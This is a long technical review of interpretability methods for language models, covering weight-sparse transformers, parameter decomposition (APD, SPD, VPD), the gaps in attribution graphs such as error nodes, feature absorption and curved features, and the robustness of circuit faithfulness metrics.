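*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) decomposes the weights of GPT-2 small into a sparse representation and extracts circuits from it.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) considered such sparse decompositions to be of limited interpretability. They instead tied each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations, which gave 442,368 pieces across GPT-2 small. In induction head 5.5 of the indirect object circuit, one piece of the query weights responds to names and one piece of the key weights responds to tokens that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Deleting another pair in S-inhibition head 8.6 suppressed that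 head's usual pattern too.

These results identify which parts of a head's weights make it attend where it does, which the diagram of 26 heads did not show. But these parts can be too broad. The key part in head 5.5 represents "token after a name" rather than "token after John", although the head needs to find the right name.

Researchers can also make attention simpler by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer tokens. Explaining 90% of an edge in its attribution graph then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the modified model rather than the original GPT-2.

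### How much of the gap is closed

For a chosen prompt and a small set of heads, researchers can now often explain why a head attended to a token and test the explanation by changing the model's answer. They couldn't do this with the original attribution graphs. But in most of the successful examples, a few kinds of feature pair stood out, and we can't infer from these examples how often that happens in ordinary text.

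One way to test whether the named features fully explain a head's attention would be to measure how much of each attention score they account for. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does this for two properties, an item's place in an order and the identity of a word. It splits a head's query into a part for each property and a remainder, then calculates how much each part contributes to the scores. A large contribution from the remainder would show that the explanation is incomplete, even if the named features make sense.

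Explaining where a head attends can also leave open how the features involved were formed. In the World War II prompt, the model attends to 1945 because a "correct answer" feature is active there. That feature seems to combine information about 1945 with information from the question about the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model combines them, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

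## Networks trained or decomposed to have small circuits

Some researchers avoid feature dictionaries and the error nodes that come with them. They either train a new network with so few connections that a person can read them, or split an existing network's weights into pieces and work out which pieces it needs for each input.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, and the sparsest models ended with only about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the stream's vector.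 Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it.

A node in their graphs is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. The smallest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to another, has three nodes and two edges.

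The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a number and keep the node only if its number is positive. They freeze each dropped node at its average activation over the training data, then adjust the numbers to minimize

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how strongly to favor small circuits. Switching a node on or off has no useful gradient, so they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. They then choose the circuit size that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. This search found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution.

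### A circuit for closing quotation marks

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
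3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the token with a large key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the value from that token, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This graph shows why the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph with fixed attention patterns would leave out. Gao and colleagues also checked that the query is nearly constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training data raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, about 18% of the increase from removing the head's output.

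The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Someone might therefore find the circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. That would be much harder for a second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, because its six channels have 283 edges.

In the bracket circuit, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model closes one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, and the full model did make it on long nested lists. They also made the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting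 unmatched brackets in a comment before it. These are good tests of the graph because they involve mistakes on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

### What a readable graph costs

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits further but worsened its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

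Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because their scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that GPUs multiply fastest. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the efficiency of dense ones or reach frontier capabilities.

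*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a label for it based on one kind of text may be incomplete.

A more serious objection is that these circuits describe models that nobody would otherwise use. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, and they offer some early evidence. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, and both kinds of model tended to predict the same tokens poorly.

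They also trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" before each attention and MLP layer that translate activations between the two. They trained the sparse model and bridges so that a run could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its value for a single one. When they translated this change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

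The bridge experiments suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark along a direction that matches a node in the sparse model. They provide less evidence about the edges, because a bridge translates activations, and the dense model could compute the same signal through different connections. The dense model's failure on long lists is also weak evidence of a shared circuit, since other ways of counting brackets could fail too. For now, it is therefore a hypothesis that the dense model uses the circuit found in the sparse model.

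### Splitting an existing network's weights

Parameter decomposition explains the original network without retraining it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and wrote it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A component can include weights from several layers. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should change the network's output only on inputs that use this fact. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components to meet three goals:

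1. **They add up to the original weights.** The training penalizes the squared difference between θ and the sum.
2. **Each input needs only a few of them.** APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the top k, and trains that output to match the original.
3. **Each component is simple.** APD penalizes a component whose matrices have high rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, while a matrix of higher rank can do several such things at once.

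Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose expected components they had worked out. One was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features in two dimensions. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and each of the five columns of W belongs to one feature. If only the third feature is active, the network needs only the third column, so the right decomposition has one component per column. APD found all five directions almost exactly, but its components were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a matrix, can find at most two components because W has only two rows.

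In a second toy network, 50 neurons computed x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, even though each function used several neurons and shared them with other functions. It also worked on a version with the neurons split between two layers, although more of the components mixed two functions.

APD is impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also requires someone to choose k in advance, and its gradient estimates can be wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

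W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads along its v and writes along its u. A small added network estimates the piece's importance, g, on each input, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). During training, the method multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays whole, one with g = 0.6 keeps at least 60% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can lose any amount. The training has four losses. Two penalize changes in the output under these random cuts, one with cuts in every layer and one with cuts in a single layer at a time. The third penalizes high importance, and the fourth keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

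On the five-feature network, the pieces now had the right length to within 1%. The method also decomposed a version that APD could not, which had an extra matrix in the middle that copied its two inputs. It could have used 20 pieces for that matrix but used two. A transcoder can describe the same copying step with more and more features, each narrower than the last, but the pieces here can't keep increasing in number because they must add up to the original weights.

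APD split the output matrix of the 50-neuron network into roughly 100 components, one per function, but the newer method found 50 pieces that always work together as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the newer method's result is correct and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k. They were originally unsure which result to expect, so this part of the toy network did not test the methods against a known solution.

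### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD also searches for the cuts that do the most damage, because random cuts can fail to reveal that a decomposition is bad.

In an extreme case, a decomposition can need only one component per prompt and still be just a list of memorized answers. Each training prompt gets its own component, which gives the right output on that prompt, and a leftover component makes everything sum to the original weights. Requiring the output to stay right when any combination of the unneeded components is removed rules this out, because the components for other prompts interfere whenever some of them remain.

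VPD split the model's 24 matrices into pieces, about 10,000 of which were ever important, with an average of 205 needed per token. Under random cuts, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. Keeping only the pieces VPD rated important raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached losses in that range after about 8% to 12% of its training compute, so the pieces VPD leaves out still matter.

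Graphs of these pieces are also much less tidy than the quotation-mark circuit. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction twice, first without searching for damaging cuts and then with that search included.

| How they pruned the graph | Nodes | Probability of "her" with the other pieces removed | Probability under damaging cuts to the other pieces |
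|---|---|---|---|
| No search for damaging cuts | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With a search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

In the six-node graph, one path carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in layer 3, and another responds to the verb and promotes a pronoun. Removing the last piece of the first path from the original model changed its top prediction to "his", so the prediction depends on this path. But the small graph leaves out the pieces that suppress other predictions. The graph for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 nodes, 95 of which were also in the 150-node princess graph.

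Bushnaq and colleagues argue that other methods that find circuits by masking parts of a network probably have the same problem. Their criticism would also apply to Gao and colleagues' pruning. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit from the otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit is necessary, but it may still be incomplete.

### Is there one right decomposition?

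Cao and colleagues tie each piece of a weight matrix to an activation feature. They object to relying on weights alone, because a matrix can be split in many ways and the weights don't determine which split reflects the model's mechanisms. They compared their method with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. For Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model four text examples on which a piece was active and one from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% for VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

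VPD's developers can answer that requiring pieces to survive every combination of cuts rules out many arbitrary splits. The comparison also came from a competing team and covered only one matrix in that model. But VPD's pieces don't fully meet that requirement. After 20 steps of searching for damaging cuts, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit faint interference from pieces that hardly matter in normal use. They acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

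In a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the largest model they had decomposed with VPD had only 67 million parameters. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

Decomposing only what a model uses for chosen inputs takes less compute than decomposing the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) did this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by putting everything else into one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the compute needed to decompose the full model. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

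### Comparison with graphs of learned features

| Graph | Node | Edge | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph with transcoders | a learned feature active on one token | activation × weight, for one prompt | a substitute for the original model |
| Weight-sparse circuit | a neuron or channel | a nonzero weight, the same for every prompt | the sparse model itself |
| Graph of VPD pieces | a piece of a weight matrix, used at one token | a gradient estimate, for one prompt | the original model's weights |

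Each node in a VPD graph is a piece of the model's weights, whereas in a transcoder graph the weights determine the edges. A VPD node is therefore closer to a step in the model's calculation than to a property of the text. VPD estimates an edge's strength by multiplying the source piece's activation, the source piece's importance, and the gradient of the target piece's activation with respect to the source's, with paths through other pieces blocked. Saturated attention heads can make these estimates too small, as they can in edge attribution patching. Transcoder graphs and weight-sparse circuits don't need such estimates.

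Using weights as nodes lets researchers edit a model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one piece of the weights writes to, so that the model predicted "o" after the first character of an emoticon, as in the surprised face ":o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples taught the model the same behavior with fewer side effects, even though the researchers chose a task that suited their method.

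They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With each method's usual training, VPD harmed the model's predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on matching objectives, although VPD's performance depended less on whether the test objective matched the training objective.

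## What the graphs leave out

Every graph described so far omits part of the network's computation. The diagram of 26 attention heads has no nodes for MLP layers, and attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given. Graphs of learned features have further gaps, which are easy to miss because the diagram can look complete.

### Activity that no feature captures

Researchers tracing a path backward through an attribution graph have to stop when they reach an error node. They also can't label error nodes in the usual way. They can label a feature by looking at other texts that activate it, since a feature is the same direction in every text. This doesn't work for an error node because it is a leftover vector that belongs to one token in one prompt.

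How much an error node obscures depends on where it is in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for malware, asking for an office macro "TAhT SEaRChEs fOS AND EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS". The model refused. Its refusal features were active at the end of the prompt, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated them. The model may have recognized "passwords" despite the spelling, but the graph provides no evidence for or against this.

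The transcoder was trained on little text like this, so its failure isn't surprising. But the failure is a serious limitation for studying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which often use strange wording.

Sparse feature circuits have the same problem, since they also depend on a dictionary. The main remedy has been to train better dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues got their largest improvement by switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders. Adding more features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

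Graphs of neurons or attention heads have no error nodes, because their nodes are parts of the network itself. Researchers still have to leave out most of those parts to make the graph readable, but they can later examine any part they omitted. They can't examine what is inside an error node unless they find a new way to break it down.

### Features that stay off

An attribution graph normally includes only the features that are active on the prompt, but a feature can also matter because something switched it off.

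Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model apologized and said it could find no record of him. In the graph, features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, and from "unknown name" features. Declining to answer therefore seems to be the default in such conversations. Without the conversation format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

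When the researchers asked the model about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were inactive or only weakly active, so an ordinary graph would show why the model chose basketball but not why it answered at all.

The researchers found the missing step by comparing the two prompts. They looked at features active on at least one of the prompts, which gave them a short list of features that could have been active for Jordan but weren't. They could then trace the inputs to those features on the Jordan prompt, because an edge measures a contribution to a feature's preactivation, which has a value even when the feature is off.

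For example, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and gets an input of 5 by default. On the Batkin prompt, the input stays at 5, so the feature is active. If features for known answers contribute −7 on the Jordan prompt, the total is −2 and the feature is off. The ordinary graph then leaves out both the feature and the −7 edge into it. Both appear once the researcher adds the inactive feature. In the real graph, "known answer" and "known entity" features supplied the negative input, and features for Michael Jordan activated them.

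The researchers tested this circuit by changing features in the model. They also asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, and one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

| Question | Original answer | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | apology | strengthen "known answer" features | a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | suppress "known answer" features | sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
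| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | activate "unknown name" features | no refusal |
| A paper by Batson | apology | activate "known answer" features | an invented answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | a paper he did not write | strongly suppress "known answer" features | refusal |

The Karpathy example suggests how this circuit can produce a false answer. His name weakly activated some "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model did not know the answer. Most of the results fit the proposed circuit, but the third row does not. The researchers also had to make changes much larger than the features' normal activations, so the circuit probably captures only part of the mechanism.

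The comparison worked because the researchers chose a suitable second prompt. Comparing Jordan with another famous athlete would not have revealed the "can't answer" features, because they would probably have been off for both. Ameisen and colleagues suggest automating more of the search by removing active features one at a time and checking which inactive features switch on. This could still miss a feature that two others suppress. If two features each contributed −7 in the example above, removing either one would leave the total at −2.

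Other graphs handle suppression differently. A sparse feature circuit based on a pair of prompts can include a feature that is active on only one of them. But on ordinary text, the method estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero, so a feature already at zero gets no score. Co-activation graphs and averaged global weights can also miss suppression, as the earlier examples showed. Weight-sparse circuits do better because an inhibitory weight is the same on every prompt and a researcher can read it directly.

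### Features that are too specific

A feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower features in a larger one, a problem known as feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, by testing how well the autoencoders' features identified a token's first letter. One feature identified N about as well as two did, but adding a second feature clearly improved the result for L, so the dictionary had split "begins with L" into at least two parts. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

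In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

The sparsity penalty encourages such gaps. Suppose the model represents "begins with L" by a direction v and adds a perpendicular direction r for the word "lion", both of length 1. A dictionary could activate one feature for v and another for r. But it could also give the "lion" feature the decoder v + r and keep the L feature off for that word, for example by giving the L feature the encoder v − r. The L feature's input would then be 1 on other words beginning with L, and 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion". The reconstruction would be just as good with one active feature instead of two. The L feature would be missing from a graph for "lion", even though the model represents the word's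 first letter.

*A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders. This makes error nodes harder to fix, because a larger dictionary can capture more of the model's activity but also make the features too narrow.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They expected a true "say 'during'" feature to be active on all twelve, but the features were narrow, and none was active on every prompt. The features also became less general as the transcoder got larger. Two graphs can therefore have no features in common even if the model uses the same mechanism for both prompts, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalization they find as a lower bound.

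The most developed remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each larger set that includes them. General features therefore have to stay active even when a more specific feature is available. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on a toy model with general and specific features. The Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true directions with very little overlap, while an ordinary autoencoder mixed them.

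*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method also substantially reduced feature splitting and absorption on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, while keeping reconstruction quality competitive. However, different training runs can still produce different features.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) identifies another problem. The smallest sets have too few features to keep related concepts apart, so a general feature can absorb parts of the specific ones. Giving the small sets less weight in training helped, and an intermediate weight did better than both the standard Matryoshka autoencoder and an ordinary one on feature splitting and two other measures. The sparsity penalty can also still keep specific features from switching on. In the idealized model of *HiPACE* (2026), once the general feature is in place, a specific feature switches on only if it reduces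 the reconstruction error by more than the penalty for using it.

These results are about autoencoders, and they don't show that an attribution graph built from Matryoshka features would be more accurate. Graphs of neurons and attention heads usually have the opposite problem, because each node does too many things.

### Groups and labels added by hand

In attribution graphs, researchers mostly deal with splitting by grouping related features into supernodes, but the differences this hides can be large.

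For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped together features for "Michael", the full name, other celebrities, and several unrelated concepts. One of these features responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Including it is reasonable if only its connection to Jordan matters on this prompt, but a reader who sees only the group's label would not expect it to respond to "synergy". One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to Texas law and government. Its legal meaning doesn't matter for naming the state capital but could matter in another prompt.

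Supernodes also make it harder to compare prompts. Supernodes with the same label may contain different features, so a matching label is weak evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for both prompts.

The simplified diagrams deliberately omit some features. When a model adds two numbers, for example, many features only detect that the prompt involves maths or raise the scores of numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues call such circuits "boring" because they don't explain which number the model chooses, but the model needs them to produce an answer. A diagram without them can explain the most interesting step and still be far from sufficient to reproduce the behaviour.

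*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automatically merges features that have the same role and name. It also identifies features that are in the same group in graphs about two different entities. This makes the grouping more consistent, but a wrong name can put a feature in the wrong group.

Features are easy to mislabel. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one addition feature "sum ends in 5", but it was an intermediate step, not the result. With the wrong label, the graph would have appeared to skip the lookup step that the calculation requires. They also had trouble distinguishing features for approximate sizes at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers, possibly because those numbers were common in the example texts.

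The researchers could check every label for addition against all the possible sums, but most concepts have no comparable test. They point out that mistakes are probably worse among the dozens of features for slightly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the relevant inputs. Labelling errors can affect any graph whose nodes people have to name, including the early graphs of image classifiers.

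### Steps that disappear

A graph can also reproduce all of a network's activity and still show the wrong sequence of steps. The cross-layer graph for Copenhagen may be an example, because it left out the reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

A small logical network shows why training can favour such shortcuts. Suppose the first layer computes X, which is on when A and B are both on, and the second computes Y, which is on when X and C are both on. A per-layer transcoder can use one feature for X and another for Y, so two features are active when A, B and C are all on.

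A cross-layer transcoder can instead learn two first-layer features:

- One detects A, B and C together. It writes X to the first layer's output and Y to the second's.
- The other detects A and B without C, and writes only X.

Now at most one feature is active at a time, and both layers' outputs are exactly right. This version therefore has a lower sparsity penalty. But its graph has no path from X to Y, which wrongly implies that removing X after the first layer would leave Y unchanged.

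The toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* produced shortcuts of this kind. A post about the same experiments also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Per-layer transcoders avoid this shortcut, but they lose more of the signal to error nodes. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", features carried 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output in the cross-layer graph and 37% in the per-layer graph. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a graph that skips steps and one in which more paths end at error nodes. Circuits of neurons or attention heads can't replace the network's steps in this way, although pruning can remove some of those steps.

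### Curved features cut into pieces

Most dictionaries represent each feature as a single direction with a single activation. This works poorly for concepts that vary continuously, which models often represent along a curve or surface that spans several dimensions. A dictionary usually covers such a shape with many features, each active on one part of it.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line. In the attribution graph for one prompt, two features represented this count, one active from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65.

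The researchers found ten such features. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The ten features were spaced along the curve, and combining the two or three active at a time approximated it well, with slight kinks near each feature. Replacing the activation in these six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

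The geometry also made a later step easier to understand. To detect that a line is nearly full, an attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, with a small offset. The head then attends most strongly to the previous line break when the count is just below the width. A graph of separate features has to represent this one rotation as many interactions between ranges of counts and ranges of widths, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

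The graph was still useful for finding the mechanism. The researchers had first tried patching and probing without it and made little progress. Describing the curve took a lot of work and was possible only because they could calculate the correct count for every token. This would be much harder for a concept like harmfulness, which has no obvious scale.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* looked for similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, including curves for years, temperatures and days of the week. None of the five types of autoencoder represented them compactly. Some features responded to years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Dividing a curve among features like this may help explain why changing one feature often has unreliable effects, since the change can push the activation off the curve. It may also explain why separate training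 runs find different features, because there are many ways to divide the same curve.

One remedy is to group related features after training, which the paper did using the couplings described earlier. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the features' decoder directions did not reliably show which features belonged together. This might be partly why Ameisen and colleagues couldn't produce all their supernodes by clustering decoder vectors. The paper describes grouping by couplings as a workaround, and it too becomes unreliable when a feature belongs partly to several concepts.

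Curves might also take up dictionary space that rarer concepts need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled how an autoencoder divides its features between concepts. Suppose the i-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving a concept n features reduces its loss to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts the dictionary discovers grows only as

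N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the dictionary's size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common curve, a dictionary of 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts. A larger dictionary could then leave many rare concepts in the error nodes.

It is unclear whether curves use up much of the dictionary in real models. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on toy shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding features soon stopped reducing the loss. If the same is true of real curves, they would not take up many of the dictionary's features.

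A more direct remedy is to let one feature have several dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trained block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. The directions within an active block can all vary freely, so the block can represent both whether a concept is present and a position on a curve. On synthetic data made of known shapes, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape, compared with about 53% for the best-matching feature in an ordinary autoencoder.

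Fel and colleagues also applied the method to InceptionV1 and found that its curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous shape representing curves. So even the circuit of carefully labelled neurons represented a single object as several nodes.

Blocks also seem to help in other models. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that blocks captured the geometry of robot-control models better than ordinary autoencoders. But a single block doesn't always capture a whole concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which one synthetic factor split across two blocks, each capturing a different part.

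Using blocks as nodes would also make the edges more complicated. The direct edge between two ordinary features is one number, but an edge between two three-dimensional features would be a 3 × 3 matrix, because each dimension of the first could affect each dimension of the second. The graph could have far fewer nodes, but a researcher would have to work out what each matrix does to the shapes it connects, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the rotation in the line-breaking circuit.

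## How completeness and faithfulness are tested

Researchers can check a graph in three main ways, though a wrong graph can pass any one of these tests. They can remove everything outside a circuit and see whether the circuit still does the task, calculate how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes, or change a feature and compare the effect with the graph's prediction.

### Three criteria for a circuit

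Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria and applied them to their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference on the task. To calculate F(C), they knocked out every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over the kind of three-name prompts they used for path patching.

1. Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
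2. Completeness: the two should still agree after someone removes the same heads from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small.
3. Minimality: every head should matter. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large.

The circuit does well on faithfulness. Its logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it achieves 87% of the model's performance.

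However, faithfulness can't show whether a circuit is missing its backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. The researchers suspect the model learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Suppose head X normally supplies a logit difference of 3, and head Y does nothing unless X is missing, in which case Y supplies the 3 instead. A circuit that contains only X is perfectly faithful, since both it and the full model score 3. But if we remove X from both, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 3, so the completeness test shows that the circuit is incomplete without Y. Y also passes the minimality test, because removing it changes the score once X is gone.

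According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), recent work usually defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to the whole model's. By that definition, X alone is the circuit, and Y is not part of it.

Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in GPT-2 when they tested a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, where 0 is a perfect match, so it looked at least as good as the full circuit. But when they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, the simpler circuit lost much more performance than the model did.

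A full completeness test of the 26-head circuit is impractical because the circuit has about 67 million subsets. Tests on random sets of heads and on whole classes of heads found no large gaps between the circuit and the full model. The researchers then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained what the model does when they are missing. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

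### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the other heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in several other reasonable ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Remove edges instead of whole heads | much higher, sometimes well over 100% |
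| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | higher |
| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

The last change can affect the score a lot. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/6, or 83%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (200% + 60%)/2, or 130%.

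This example also shows how an average can hide large errors. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across real prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but does much better or worse than it on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

They also argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the characters. Setting that edge to zero removes this information and breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether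 keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

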